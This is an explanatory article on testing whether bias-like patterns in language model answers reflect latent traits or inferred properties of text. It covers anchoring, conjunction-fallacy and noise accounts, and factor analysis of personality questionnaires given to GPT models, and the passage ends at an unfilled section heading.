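# Do human-like biases in language model outputs reflect latent variables, and how is that tested?

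## Bias-like patterns and the latent variables proposed to explain them

Researchers routinely give large language models questions that psychologists devised for people, and the answers often show patterns resembling human cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgement from a norm such as the rules of probability. Researchers disagree about why. Some explain the patterns with a latent variable, a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from its presumed effects. The variable might be a trait of the model, comparable to a person's appetite for risk, or a property of the texts the model learned from, such as a writer's stance or a source's reliability.

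One example is anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave six small open models two versions of a classic anchoring question. In one version, the model is told that a roulette wheel landed on 10, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than 10, and finally asked for its best guess. The other version is identical except that 65 replaces 10. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran this experiment on people, the median guess was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. On a set of similar questions, the models' estimates also tended to be higher after the higher number, though the size of the shift varied a good deal and the estimates occasionally moved the other way.

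A roulette wheel gives no information about the United Nations, so the two answers should agree. The difference between them shows that the number affected the output, but not how, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the models share the mental process behind human anchoring. The neutral term for such a result is a bias-like pattern, meaning an output that resembles a human bias, with its cause left open.

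### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, starting with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The model predicts the next token in passages from a very large body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. This repeats over billions of steps.

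That procedure does not directly reward truth or sound judgement. Developers therefore usually add finetuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of material, often instructions paired with good answers. In one common form, people rank several outputs by quality, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the first model. Human habits can enter at either stage. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with two GPT-4 models, lists both training data and human annotations among the sources of bias.

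A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a question can influence the model only through the context window, the text the model can process at once. That influence can still be large. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations, many models will translate the next English sentence, an ability known as in-context learning.

Software turns probabilities into an answer by selecting a token, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer. At higher temperatures, repeated runs differ, and an experimenter can collect a hundred answers from one model. These are all draws from a single probability distribution, so they are quite unlike answers from a hundred people.

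### Early experiments with GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in psychology experiments. They gave twelve short scenarios to GPT-3, a model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, at temperature 0. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or both a bank teller and an active feminist. Two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, yet GPT-3 chose the combination, as people commonly do. It answered six of the twelve correctly. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like because each was either correct or a mistake people often make.

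They nevertheless declined to conclude that GPT-3 could pass for a human participant. Many of the scenarios are famous, so the training data may have contained them. Small edits to the scenarios also produced answers that no attentive person would give. In one scenario, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. It also solved a well-known card puzzle but failed it when the same four cards appeared in a different order.

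Binz and Schulz therefore turned to tasks that a program could generate trial by trial. In choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described in people, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower. In another task, it tended to repeat whichever option had appeared more often in the prompt. They attributed this partly to training, because in ordinary text a phrase that has just occurred is likely to occur again. People also repeat themselves, so this is an early example of a human-like pattern with a plausible cause that has little to do with human psychology.

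Evidence from models after GPT-3 is mixed. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported priming and several number effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote in *Machine Psychology* (2024) that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the newest models of the time, perhaps because those models reasoned better and perhaps because the test items had leaked into their training data. Anchoring seems to be an exception. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites recent findings of anchoring-like effects in estimation, negotiation and decision tasks.

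### A latent trait behind many answers

Psychologists have no instrument that reads off a person's risk preference. They ask many questions whose answers the preference should affect, and infer it from the way the answers go together. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) applies this reasoning to language models. The usual equation, in the notation of *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, is

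xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

or, in words, answer = loading × trait + error. Here xᵢ is a respondent's answer to item i. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the respondent's level of the trait and has no subscript, because one and the same level feeds into every answer. The loading λᵢ (lambda) measures how strongly item i reflects the trait, and the error εᵢ (epsilon) collects everything else that moved that particular answer.

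Researchers can check the equation against the correlations between items. If all quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are independent of the trait and of one another, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4. Among respondents with exactly the same level of the trait, the correlation should be zero, since only the trait connects the answers. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations. It needs respondents who differ, so a single model that answers each item once is not enough, and researchers need to compare many models or many differently prompted versions of one model.

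A good fit does not prove that the trait exists. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a paper on psychological measurement, points out that a trait can cause answers only if it exists in the respondent. The equation will fit any set of answers with the right correlations, including answers that correlate because the respondent tends to agree with every item. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* similarly warns that the diagrams accompanying such equations depict a causal hypothesis and do not prove it.

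### A latent variable behind the text

The phrase "latent variables in the data" also has a quite different meaning, in which the data are the training texts. The wording of a product review depends on whether the reviewer liked the product, and an answer on a forum depends on whether its author knew the subject. Often the text never states these things. A model that can estimate them from the opening sentences will still predict the remaining ones better, so training to predict text gives it a reason to do so. A property of this kind is a generative latent variable, and its role in prediction is

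p(y | c) = Σ p(y | z, c) × p(z | c)

where the sum Σ runs over every possible value of z. The context c is the text so far, usually the prompt, and y is a possible continuation. The letter z stands for one value of the unstated property, for instance "the author is reliable". The term p(z | c) is the probability of that value given the prompt, and p(y | z, c) is the probability of the continuation if that value holds. Each value of z thus contributes its own prediction, weighted by how well the prompt supports it.

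*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a form of this equation with an integral in place of the sum. In its example, the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian make it probable that the hidden topic links names to nationalities, so "Polish" becomes the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was". The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and the experiments used a small artificial dataset. The paper therefore shows that in-context learning can arise in this way, but doesn't establish whether it does in large models trained on messy web text.

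In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) applied the idea of latent variables to the people who write the texts. He claimed that language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations causally affect what the model generates.

His simplest illustration is an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe the propositions in set A, B-type authors believe those in set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, the equation can be worked through by hand. Before the first sentence, each type of author has a probability of 1/3. If the article opens with a proposition from set A, the author cannot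 be B-type. An A-type author was twice as likely to write that proposition as an O-type author, who draws from a pool twice the size, so the probabilities become 2/3 for A-type and 1/3 for O-type. An A-type author always continues with another proposition from set A, and an O-type author does so half the time. The probability that the next proposition comes from set A is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. After five propositions in a row from set A, the probability of an A-type author is 32/33.

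Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 artificial articles of this kind, without labeling their authors. A linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. One generated article could contradict the next, and the network's output was consistent only within an article, where the text implied a particular author.

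A bias-like pattern may therefore belong to the author the prompt implies, with the model merely continuing that author's text. Andreas cites a supporting result from full-sized models. On questions where the most common answer on the internet is wrong, a neutral prompt yielded about 38% truthful answers. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither prompt contained information about the questions. The best prompt still left 42% of answers untruthful, and Andreas stresses that such experiments reveal only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

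Whether a language model infers an author's stance is an empirical question. Some critics would dismiss latent-variable explanations because a model only predicts the next token, an inference Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A low-level description of a system does not show that the system lacks a higher-level capacity, just as describing a piano's hammers and strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony.

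A latent trait should persist across unrelated items, while a generative latent variable, as an inferred property of the text, should change when the prompt supplies different evidence about it. The two can still produce similar patterns of answers. If finetuning made one kind of author probable regardless of the prompt, p(z | c) would favor that kind of author for every prompt, and the answers would correlate across items much as they would with a trait.

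### Rival explanations

The same bias-like pattern can have several other explanations. The simplest is that the model has memorised the test item together with the usual human answer. If so, the pattern should weaken or disappear on new items with the same structure but different names, numbers and order. Because of possible memorisation, Valencia-Clavijo left the famous African-countries question out of his totals. A single rewording is weak evidence, though, because models are so sensitive to wording that an answer may change for unrelated reasons. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend large sets of varied prompts.

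Random noise could also explain a pattern when the temperature is above 0 or there are few prompts. Noise has no preferred direction, so it should average out over repeated runs and paraphrases, whereas a bias should persist. The experimenter's choices also add variation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes one anchoring test with 2,430 specifications, which combine different models, personas, questions and rules for outliers, to show how such choices can lead to different conclusions. A pattern that appears under only a few specifications gives little reason to look for a deeper explanation.

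A response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of what the item says. For example, a model may favour the option that comes last in the prompt, or a token that was common in training. Reversing the order of the options, or rewording an item so that agreement expresses the opposite attitude, separates this tendency from a trait. If the answer reflects a trait, the model will switch to the option that now expresses the same attitude, whereas a response bias will keep it choosing the same position or label.

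Plain imitation is harder to exclude. People anchor, and some of what they wrote while doing so is presumably in the training data, so a model could reproduce the pattern because similar words led to similar answers there. The generative latent variable account is close to this, since it also describes a model that continues text as its author would, but the two accounts differ in what should change the bias. Under plain imitation, the bias should depend on how closely the prompt resembles particular biased passages, and training without those passages should reduce it. If the model instead infers a property of the text's source, changing the evidence about that property should shift the answer, even when the subject is new and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

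The last alternative explanation is a heuristic, a shortcut that simplifies a judgement, such as "answer near the most recent number". A model using this shortcut should move towards the number equally whether it came from a roulette wheel or a census, and should do so even on subjects very different from those in the classic experiments. Sensitivity to the source would count against this simple rule, but a more refined shortcut could take the source into account. Numbers near a question are often relevant in ordinary text, so a model trained on such text might learn a rule that approximates the weighted sum above without computing it. The model's answers alone may not show whether it uses such a rule or computes the sum, in which case the evidence has to come from its internal activity.

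## Establishing that there is a bias to explain

A latent variable can explain a bias only if the bias exists. One odd answer doesn't establish that, because the model may have misread the question, reproduced a familiar sentence or drawn an unlikely token. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers to two versions of one question, a treatment prompt and a control prompt, that differ only in the element expected to cause the bias. They express the difference as a score, then repeat the comparison on new items and over many runs.

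### Matched prompts and a bias score

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, applied this design to 30 biases in 20 models. Each test gives the model the role of a manager making a decision. In one anchoring test, the model is a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, allocating a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. In the control prompt, it chooses an allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is the same except for an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two prompts in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other.

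The score for a pair of answers is

b = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the answer to the control prompt and a₂ the answer to the treatment prompt. The formula measures distances on the answer scale from the reference points y₁ and y₂, and k is +1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased. Dividing by the larger distance keeps the score between −1 and 1. Most tests don't use the reference points, so the formula becomes k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂).

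Suppose the marketing manager allocates 40% without the anchor and 60% with it. Use 90%, the option nearest the anchor, as both reference points, and let k be +1. The control answer is 50 points from the reference and the treatment answer is 30 points from it, so the score is (50 − 30) / 50, or 0.4, which means the anchor brought the answer 40% closer to the reference. If the treatment answer had been 30%, the score would have been (50 − 60) / 60, or about −0.17.

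The score measures relative closeness, so a small shift can score higher than a large one. With the same reference point of 90%, a move from 80% to 90% scores the maximum of 1 because the second answer matches the reference. A move from 10% to 80% is seven times as large but scores only 0.875. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs the raw answers as well.

Malberg and colleagues wrote one template per bias and combined each template with 200 management scenarios, each in five variants, to produce 30,000 different tests. GPT-4o filled in details such as the job and the company, and the software copied the same details into both prompts of a pair. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. They also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests to guard against response bias.

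The mean anchoring score across the 20 models was 0.39, and individual models ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. Scores for most of the other biases were also positive on average, meaning that the models erred in the same direction as people. Status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, was a clear exception, as the models tended to favour change.

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose its answers at random. Its average score was close to zero because positive and negative scores cancelled out. When the researchers ignored the signs, the program averaged 0.54, while the real models averaged between 0.32 and 0.41. A large score on a single test is therefore poor evidence of bias, and many scores with the same sign are needed to show it.

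Even a consistent shift may not be a bias. Someone who asks a manager about spending more than 87% may have chosen that figure for a reason, whereas a number from a roulette wheel is random, so the manager might reasonably adjust toward the figure. Whether the shift is an error depends on the norm used to judge the answer.

### Newer and larger models

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. Larger models gave the intuitive answer more often, until the ChatGPT models began to answer most of the puzzles correctly. The finding holds for those puzzles, but later tests with a wider range of tasks do not support a general disappearance of bias. Malberg and colleagues evaluated 20 models, including GPT-4o, on 30 tests, and every model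 showed substantial bias on at least some of them. Neither size nor general ability had a clear relationship with the overall amount of bias.

In a larger study, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) came to a somewhat different conclusion about model size. They tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.8 million responses. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways and presented every scenario at five levels of detail. They then counted how often each model chose the answer they had classed as biased. The share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters.

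Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57% in the smallest model to 31% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the 72-billion-parameter model did no better. Size also mattered much more for some biases than for others. It accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores for interpretation bias, the habit of reading a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous situation, but only about 2% for anchoring. Knipper and colleagues summarise the effect of size with the figure 39.5%, but its meaning is unclear because their abstract presents it as the proportion of cases that improved and their conclusion presents it as the largest reduction.

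More detailed prompts slightly reduced the average share of biased answers, from 39.0% to 34.5%, but some biases became more common. Availability bias, which means judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, fell by up to 14.9 percentage points. Overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by a person's character when circumstances may be responsible, increased. The abstract gives that increase as up to 8.8%, but in the paper's results table it is 14.4 points, from 33.3% to 47.7%.

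These percentages are less informative than they look because the study had no matched control prompts. One of its examples describes a room full of people who start laughing as you walk in, and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that answered at random would appear biased two-thirds of the time. Some of the smallest models may not have understood the scenarios.

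The norm can also be debatable. Another illustration offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues class the certain 100 as the biased choice. But a person who needs exactly 100 coins would be right to take them. Comparing answers to two equivalent versions of the choice would avoid this problem, since answering them inconsistently is an error whatever the person's attitude to risk.

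### Memorised wording and the conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy, which GPT-3 commits in the Linda problem, violates a much firmer norm. A respondent who rates P(A and B) above P(B) has broken a rule of probability, whatever they believe about the world.

The Linda problem itself is now a bad test, though, because a modern model could have memorised either answer. Its training data will contain both the usual mistake and many explanations of it, so a wrong answer could simply repeat the human error, and a correct one could come from a textbook.

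Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, proposed a way to detect token bias. A model has this bias if changing words that don't affect the logic, such as replacing the name Linda with Bob, changes its answer. A model that applied the rule of probability would give the same answer to both versions. They tested models on controlled variations of conjunction problems and syllogisms, and concluded that most relied heavily on superficial patterns, even where the models did well on the classic versions.

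Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, replaced suggestive words with meaningless codes, which they call hashing. They began with a newer variant of the Linda problem, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. The models had to judge whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 each received the question 20 times, and none of the 80 responses was correct. The models chose "an artist who likes to read" in 61 responses, and Gemini declined to choose in the other 19.

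In the hashed versions, codes replaced familiar words, so "colourful coat" became "a214s" and "artist" became "b321". The models now answered correctly 13 times out of 40 when the prompt included neutral descriptions of the codes, such as "type of occupation", and 14 times out of 40 when it left most of them out. These totals suggest that the familiar words may have caused about a third of the errors, but the results for individual models are much less consistent.

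| Model | Original wording | Codes with descriptions | Codes with few descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4 and Gemini almost exactly swapped places when the descriptions changed, although the logical structure of the question stayed the same. This is good evidence of sensitivity to wording but weaker evidence of memorisation, because hashing hides both the phrases a model may have seen before and the stereotype of the bohemian artist, which makes the combination tempting. A model that had never seen the puzzle but was swayed by the stereotype should also improve under hashing. Changing only the name, such as from Linda to Bob, leaves the stereotype largely intact and so gives a cleaner test of memory for the wording.

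Chadimová and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a very low temperature and with a fixed random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Twenty runs under those conditions come close to one run copied twenty times, so treating them as independent in a statistical test will exaggerate the certainty of the result.

A second experiment used a counting task, in which two more recent models had to find combinations of traits that recurred in a small table of animals. Llama 3.1 found 194 of 235 combinations in the ordinary table, 201 in a table of false facts, such as six-legged rabbits, and 230 when codes replaced the traits. GPT-4o found 213, 212 and 225, respectively. Removing meaningful words helped both models, but the reason may have little to do with knowledge that contradicts the table. If general knowledge about animals had been interfering, the false table should have been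 harder than the ordinary one, but Llama 3.1 did slightly better on it and GPT-4o did about as well.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

All the models in the café experiment are several generations old. The best evidence on the conjunction fallacy in a more recent model comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). It took its questions from an earlier study in which Americans judged how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states, shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Some questions were about a single state and others about a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. None of them used a character sketch or a famous puzzle.

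The human data came from 553 participants, who each gave 78 judgements on a scale from 0 to 100. Imannezhad and colleagues ran one GPT-5 session for each participant, with a prompt that assigned the model that participant's age, gender, education and home state. They repeated the original instructions, including the request for quick, intuitive estimates, and limited the session history in the model's context to those instructions and the seven most recent questions and answers.

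People judged a combination more probable than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. Double fallacies, in which the combination is judged more probable than both of its parts, made up 37% of people's errors but only 0.5% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 had an advantage over the participants because its training data included the election result. Imannezhad and colleagues therefore ran 100 more sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. The rate of conjunction fallacies fell further, to 12.9%, so knowing the result does not explain why GPT-5 did better than people.

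The model almost perfectly followed another rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. When people judged Trump's and Biden's chances in the same state, the sum differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. GPT-5's average error was 0.00004. But the set-up may have made this easy. The session opened with the six questions about single states, and the model could always see its last seven answers. After giving Trump 60% in Ohio, for example, it only had to subtract that from 100 to get Biden's chances. The participants could have done the same and often didn't, but the result is stronger evidence that GPT-5 is consistent with answers it can still see than that its estimates are good.

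Imannezhad and colleagues think the pattern of remaining errors resembles the predictions of an early quantum model of judgement, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics to describe how considering one event changes a person's view of the next. That model allows single fallacies but rules out double ones. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance could be an artefact of GPT-5 making so few errors, and a simpler explanation is also possible.

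### When noise looks like a fallacy

Suppose a judge believes that P(B) is 0.35 and P(A and B) is 0.32, which is consistent. Each time the judge states a probability, the number is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The stated P(B) is then higher than the stated P(A and B) by 0.03 on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07. In about 34% of pairs, the judge will state a higher probability for A and B than for B, which is the conjunction fallacy, even though the judge has no bias.

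When a study counts a violation whenever the combination is rated more probable than either part, as this one did, noise can produce even higher rates. If A, B and their combination are almost equally probable, each of the three noisy ratings is equally likely to be the lowest, so the combination will exceed at least one of the others two-thirds of the time. The human rate of 58.5% is below that limit, so it does not prove bias on its own.

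Repetition is the obvious remedy. If the judge in the example gives 25 independent judgements of each probability and averages them, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the averages break the rule less than 2% of the time. (Rerunning one model deals only with randomness in its answers. Training the same model again with a different seed can also change its biases.)

Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly rational*, showed that noise can have a direction. In their account, people estimate a probability by recalling instances and counting those that fit, but misread each instance with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

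(1 − 2d) × P + d

which pulls every estimate towards one half. With d = 0.1, a true probability of 0.35 becomes 0.38 on average. Costello and Watts assume that people misread combinations more often, because they are more complicated. If d is 0.2 for the combination, its true probability of 0.32 becomes 0.392, which is more than 0.38. The average judgement now breaks the rule, and no amount of repetition will repair it, even though the underlying beliefs are consistent.

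To test this account, researchers use sums that should come to zero. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases in which both are true twice. P(A or B) counts them once and P(A and B) counts them once more, so

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If d is the same for all four judgements, the two positive terms add 2d and the two negative terms subtract it, so the average should stay at zero. Other identities lack this balance. For example, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) would also equal zero without noise, but it has two positive terms and one negative, so noise leaves an average of d. The noise account therefore predicts which sums will average zero, which will not, and by how much they will differ from it. Carelessness with the word "and" would not, by itself, give a reason to expect that pattern.

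Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested language models on sums of this kind. The models' judgements were often inconsistent, with systematic departures from zero that resembled those of people. When a model judged the same event many times, its answers varied most for events of moderate probability and least for those near 0 or 1, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest an explanation based on a related theory, the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person combines a few remembered or imagined instances with a prior expectation. They connect this to the idea that a language model performs implicit Bayesian inference when it predicts text. If they are right, the incoherence would be a by-product of inference about unobserved variables.

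The same identity casts a different light on GPT-5. It can be rearranged as

P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B)

The left side is positive when a respondent commits the conjunction fallacy, and the right side is positive when they commit the disjunction fallacy, which means judging "A or B" less probable than A. Anyone whose answers satisfy the identity must therefore commit both or neither. GPT-5's rates were 18.8% and 18.7%, and the two correlated at 0.97 across sessions. Imannezhad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that one mechanism produces both errors, but answers that roughly obey the addition rule would produce the same correlation. In people the rates were also similar, at 58.5% and 57.5%, but the correlation was only 0.03. That low correlation is hard to explain by noise alone, because people with noisier judgement should make more of both errors.

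Small errors might explain why GPT-5 sometimes gives the combination too high a probability, which the identity does not explain. In GPT-5's answers, Trump's chance of winning was roughly 91% in Missouri and 30% in Michigan. A candidate strong enough to win Michigan would almost certainly win Missouri, so "Trump wins both" should be only slightly less probable than "Trump wins Michigan". An error of one or two percentage points is enough to reverse that order. Lifting the combination above Missouri too would take an error of about 60 points, which would account for the near absence of double fallacies without any quantum model.

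The data to check this already exist. The assigned personas had little effect on GPT-5's fallacy rates, so the sessions are nearly equivalent to asking the same questions several hundred times. If the average judgement for "both" is below the average for Michigan, most of the 18.8% is random variation and there is little for a latent variable to explain. If it is above, GPT-5 systematically overrates combinations or underrates their parts.

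## Testing whether answers share a human-like trait

A bias that persists across new items and repeated runs may still be specific to one kind of question, whereas a latent trait should affect answers to many kinds. If a model has something like a cautious disposition, it should prefer sure gains in gambles, safe options in business scenarios and mild statements in a questionnaire. Respondents who score high on one of these measures should also tend to score high on the others, which factor analysis can test. Most researchers who have applied it to language models used personality questionnaires, so this section starts with the evidence on personality.

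### Factor analysis step by step

The researcher first decides what counts as a respondent. In a human study, each row of the data table is a person. With language models, a row could be one run of a model, one character the model plays, or one of many models. Any factor found in the data describes differences between those runs, characters, or models.

The items must then vary and correlate. If every respondent gives the same answer to an item, its correlations with other items are undefined and the analysis can't use it. Bartlett's test compares the observed correlations with the hypothesis that all of them are zero, in which case there would be nothing for a factor to explain. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin (KMO) index is more demanding:

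KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σp²)

The sums run over all pairs of items, where r is the correlation between two items and p is their partial correlation after controlling for all the other items. When one trait connects many items, the other items account for most of the correlation between any two, so p is small and the KMO index approaches 1. For example, three items that all correlate at 0.5 have partial correlations of 1/3 and a KMO of 0.69. If items correlate only in isolated pairs, p equals r and the KMO is 0.5. Researchers usually want a KMO above 0.6.

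Confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure that the researcher specifies in advance. Each item may load only on the factor it is supposed to measure, and the software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Two common measures of the remaining misfit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

CFI = 1 − (χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

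RMSEA = √[(χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (dfₘ × (N − 1))]

χ² (chi-squared) measures misfit, and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the χ² that a correct model would produce by chance. The subscript m marks the expected model, 0 marks a baseline model in which no items are related, and N is the number of respondents. A CFI of 0.75 therefore means that the expected model's excess misfit, χ² − df, is a quarter of the baseline's. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) is similar to the CFI but penalises complicated models more heavily. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical difference between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. By convention, a model fits well if it has a CFI and TLI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08.

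If the expected structure doesn't fit, researchers can use exploratory factor analysis, which lets every item load on every factor. They choose how many factors to keep, then rotate the solution. Rotation changes how the factors divide up the correlations between items, but not how well the factors reproduce those correlations. Researchers hope to find a simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and hardly at all on the others.

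Comparing the average scores of two groups makes sense only if the expected structure holds within each group. The comparison also requires a stricter condition, measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. The loadings must match, and so must the intercepts, the answers expected at a given level of the trait. Otherwise two groups with the same level of the trait could have different averages.

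### People and GPT models on the same questionnaires

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg followed this procedure in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025). They had usable data from 365 people in the United Kingdom, and 399 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo. For each response, the model answered two full questionnaires in a single prompt, at a random temperature between 0 and 1. The first questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, has ten items for each of six personality dimensions, such as extraversion and honesty-humility. The second, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, has 42 items on psychopathy, entitlement, cruelty and rage. It appeared in December 2021, after the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 ended, so neither could have memorised it.

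GPT-4 Turbo was excluded at the start because it gave the same answer to some items every time. On the dark-trait scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed Bartlett's test but failed the KMO check. On the HEXACO, both models passed both tests, but the confirmatory analysis then failed. For GPT-3.5, the software estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 it did not converge on a solution.

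The human data did not fit well either. The SRMR was 0.08 and the RMSEA 0.07, but the CFI was only 0.75, far below the usual threshold. People and models differed more clearly in the exploratory analysis. The human data gave seven factors instead of six, and the items mostly grouped as the theory predicts. In the data from both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement indicates a low level of the trait. These items share the direction of their wording. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and found no sensible structure at any temperature.

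All three models scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on sadistic cruelty, with a mean of 1.68 against 1.15 on a scale from 1 to 6. Honesty-humility should correlate negatively with psychopathy, and the correlation was −0.57 in people and −0.24 in GPT-4, but +0.41 in GPT-3.5. A researcher with only these averages and correlations might have reached a different conclusion, that the questionnaires work for GPT-4 and that GPT-3.5 has a worrying character.

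The published standard deviations point to a more mundane explanation for GPT-3.5. Its cruelty scores averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 6. With that mean, the standard deviation can be at most 1.71, which would require every score to be exactly 1 or 6, and the actual figure was 1.66. So in about one response in seven, GPT-3.5 must have chosen the top of the scale for nearly every cruelty item, and in the others it chose the bottom. The means and standard deviations for the other three dark traits are almost identical, so the same responses were probably extreme on all four.

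This also changes how the failed KMO check can be interpreted. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that no factor underlies the dark-trait answers. But the items in the same data were nearly redundant, which makes partial correlations unstable and can lower the KMO. GPT-3.5's answers may have failed the check because almost all of them moved together. One variable would then explain most of the variation, but that variable would be which end of the scale the model happened to choose in each response. Since the model wrote all its answers as one text, the first few could have set the pattern for the rest.

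All three models come from one developer and are now several generations old, so the breakdown may be specific to them, though the question it raises about repeated runs applies to any model.

### One respondent or four hundred

Factor analysis can find a trait only if the respondents differ in it. If one very extraverted person answered the same questionnaire 400 times, the analysis would find no extraversion factor, however strongly the answers depended on extraversion. If 400 runs of GPT-4 resemble one person answering 400 times, the missing factor structure is almost no evidence about whether GPT-4 has a stable level of extraversion.

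Peereboom and colleagues treat each model as a population, which they acknowledge may be wrong. They argue that a model's honesty and dark-trait scores should correlate in the expected direction even if the model is more like an individual, but a correlation across people need not hold within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation of −0.02 between honesty and psychopathy is about what one would expect from a single respondent whose honesty and psychopathy hardly change.

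The study establishes that runs of these models can't substitute for a sample of people, because variation between runs isn't structured like variation between people. To learn more about traits, researchers have to introduce differences deliberately, either by asking one model to play many characters or by comparing many models.

### Characters as respondents

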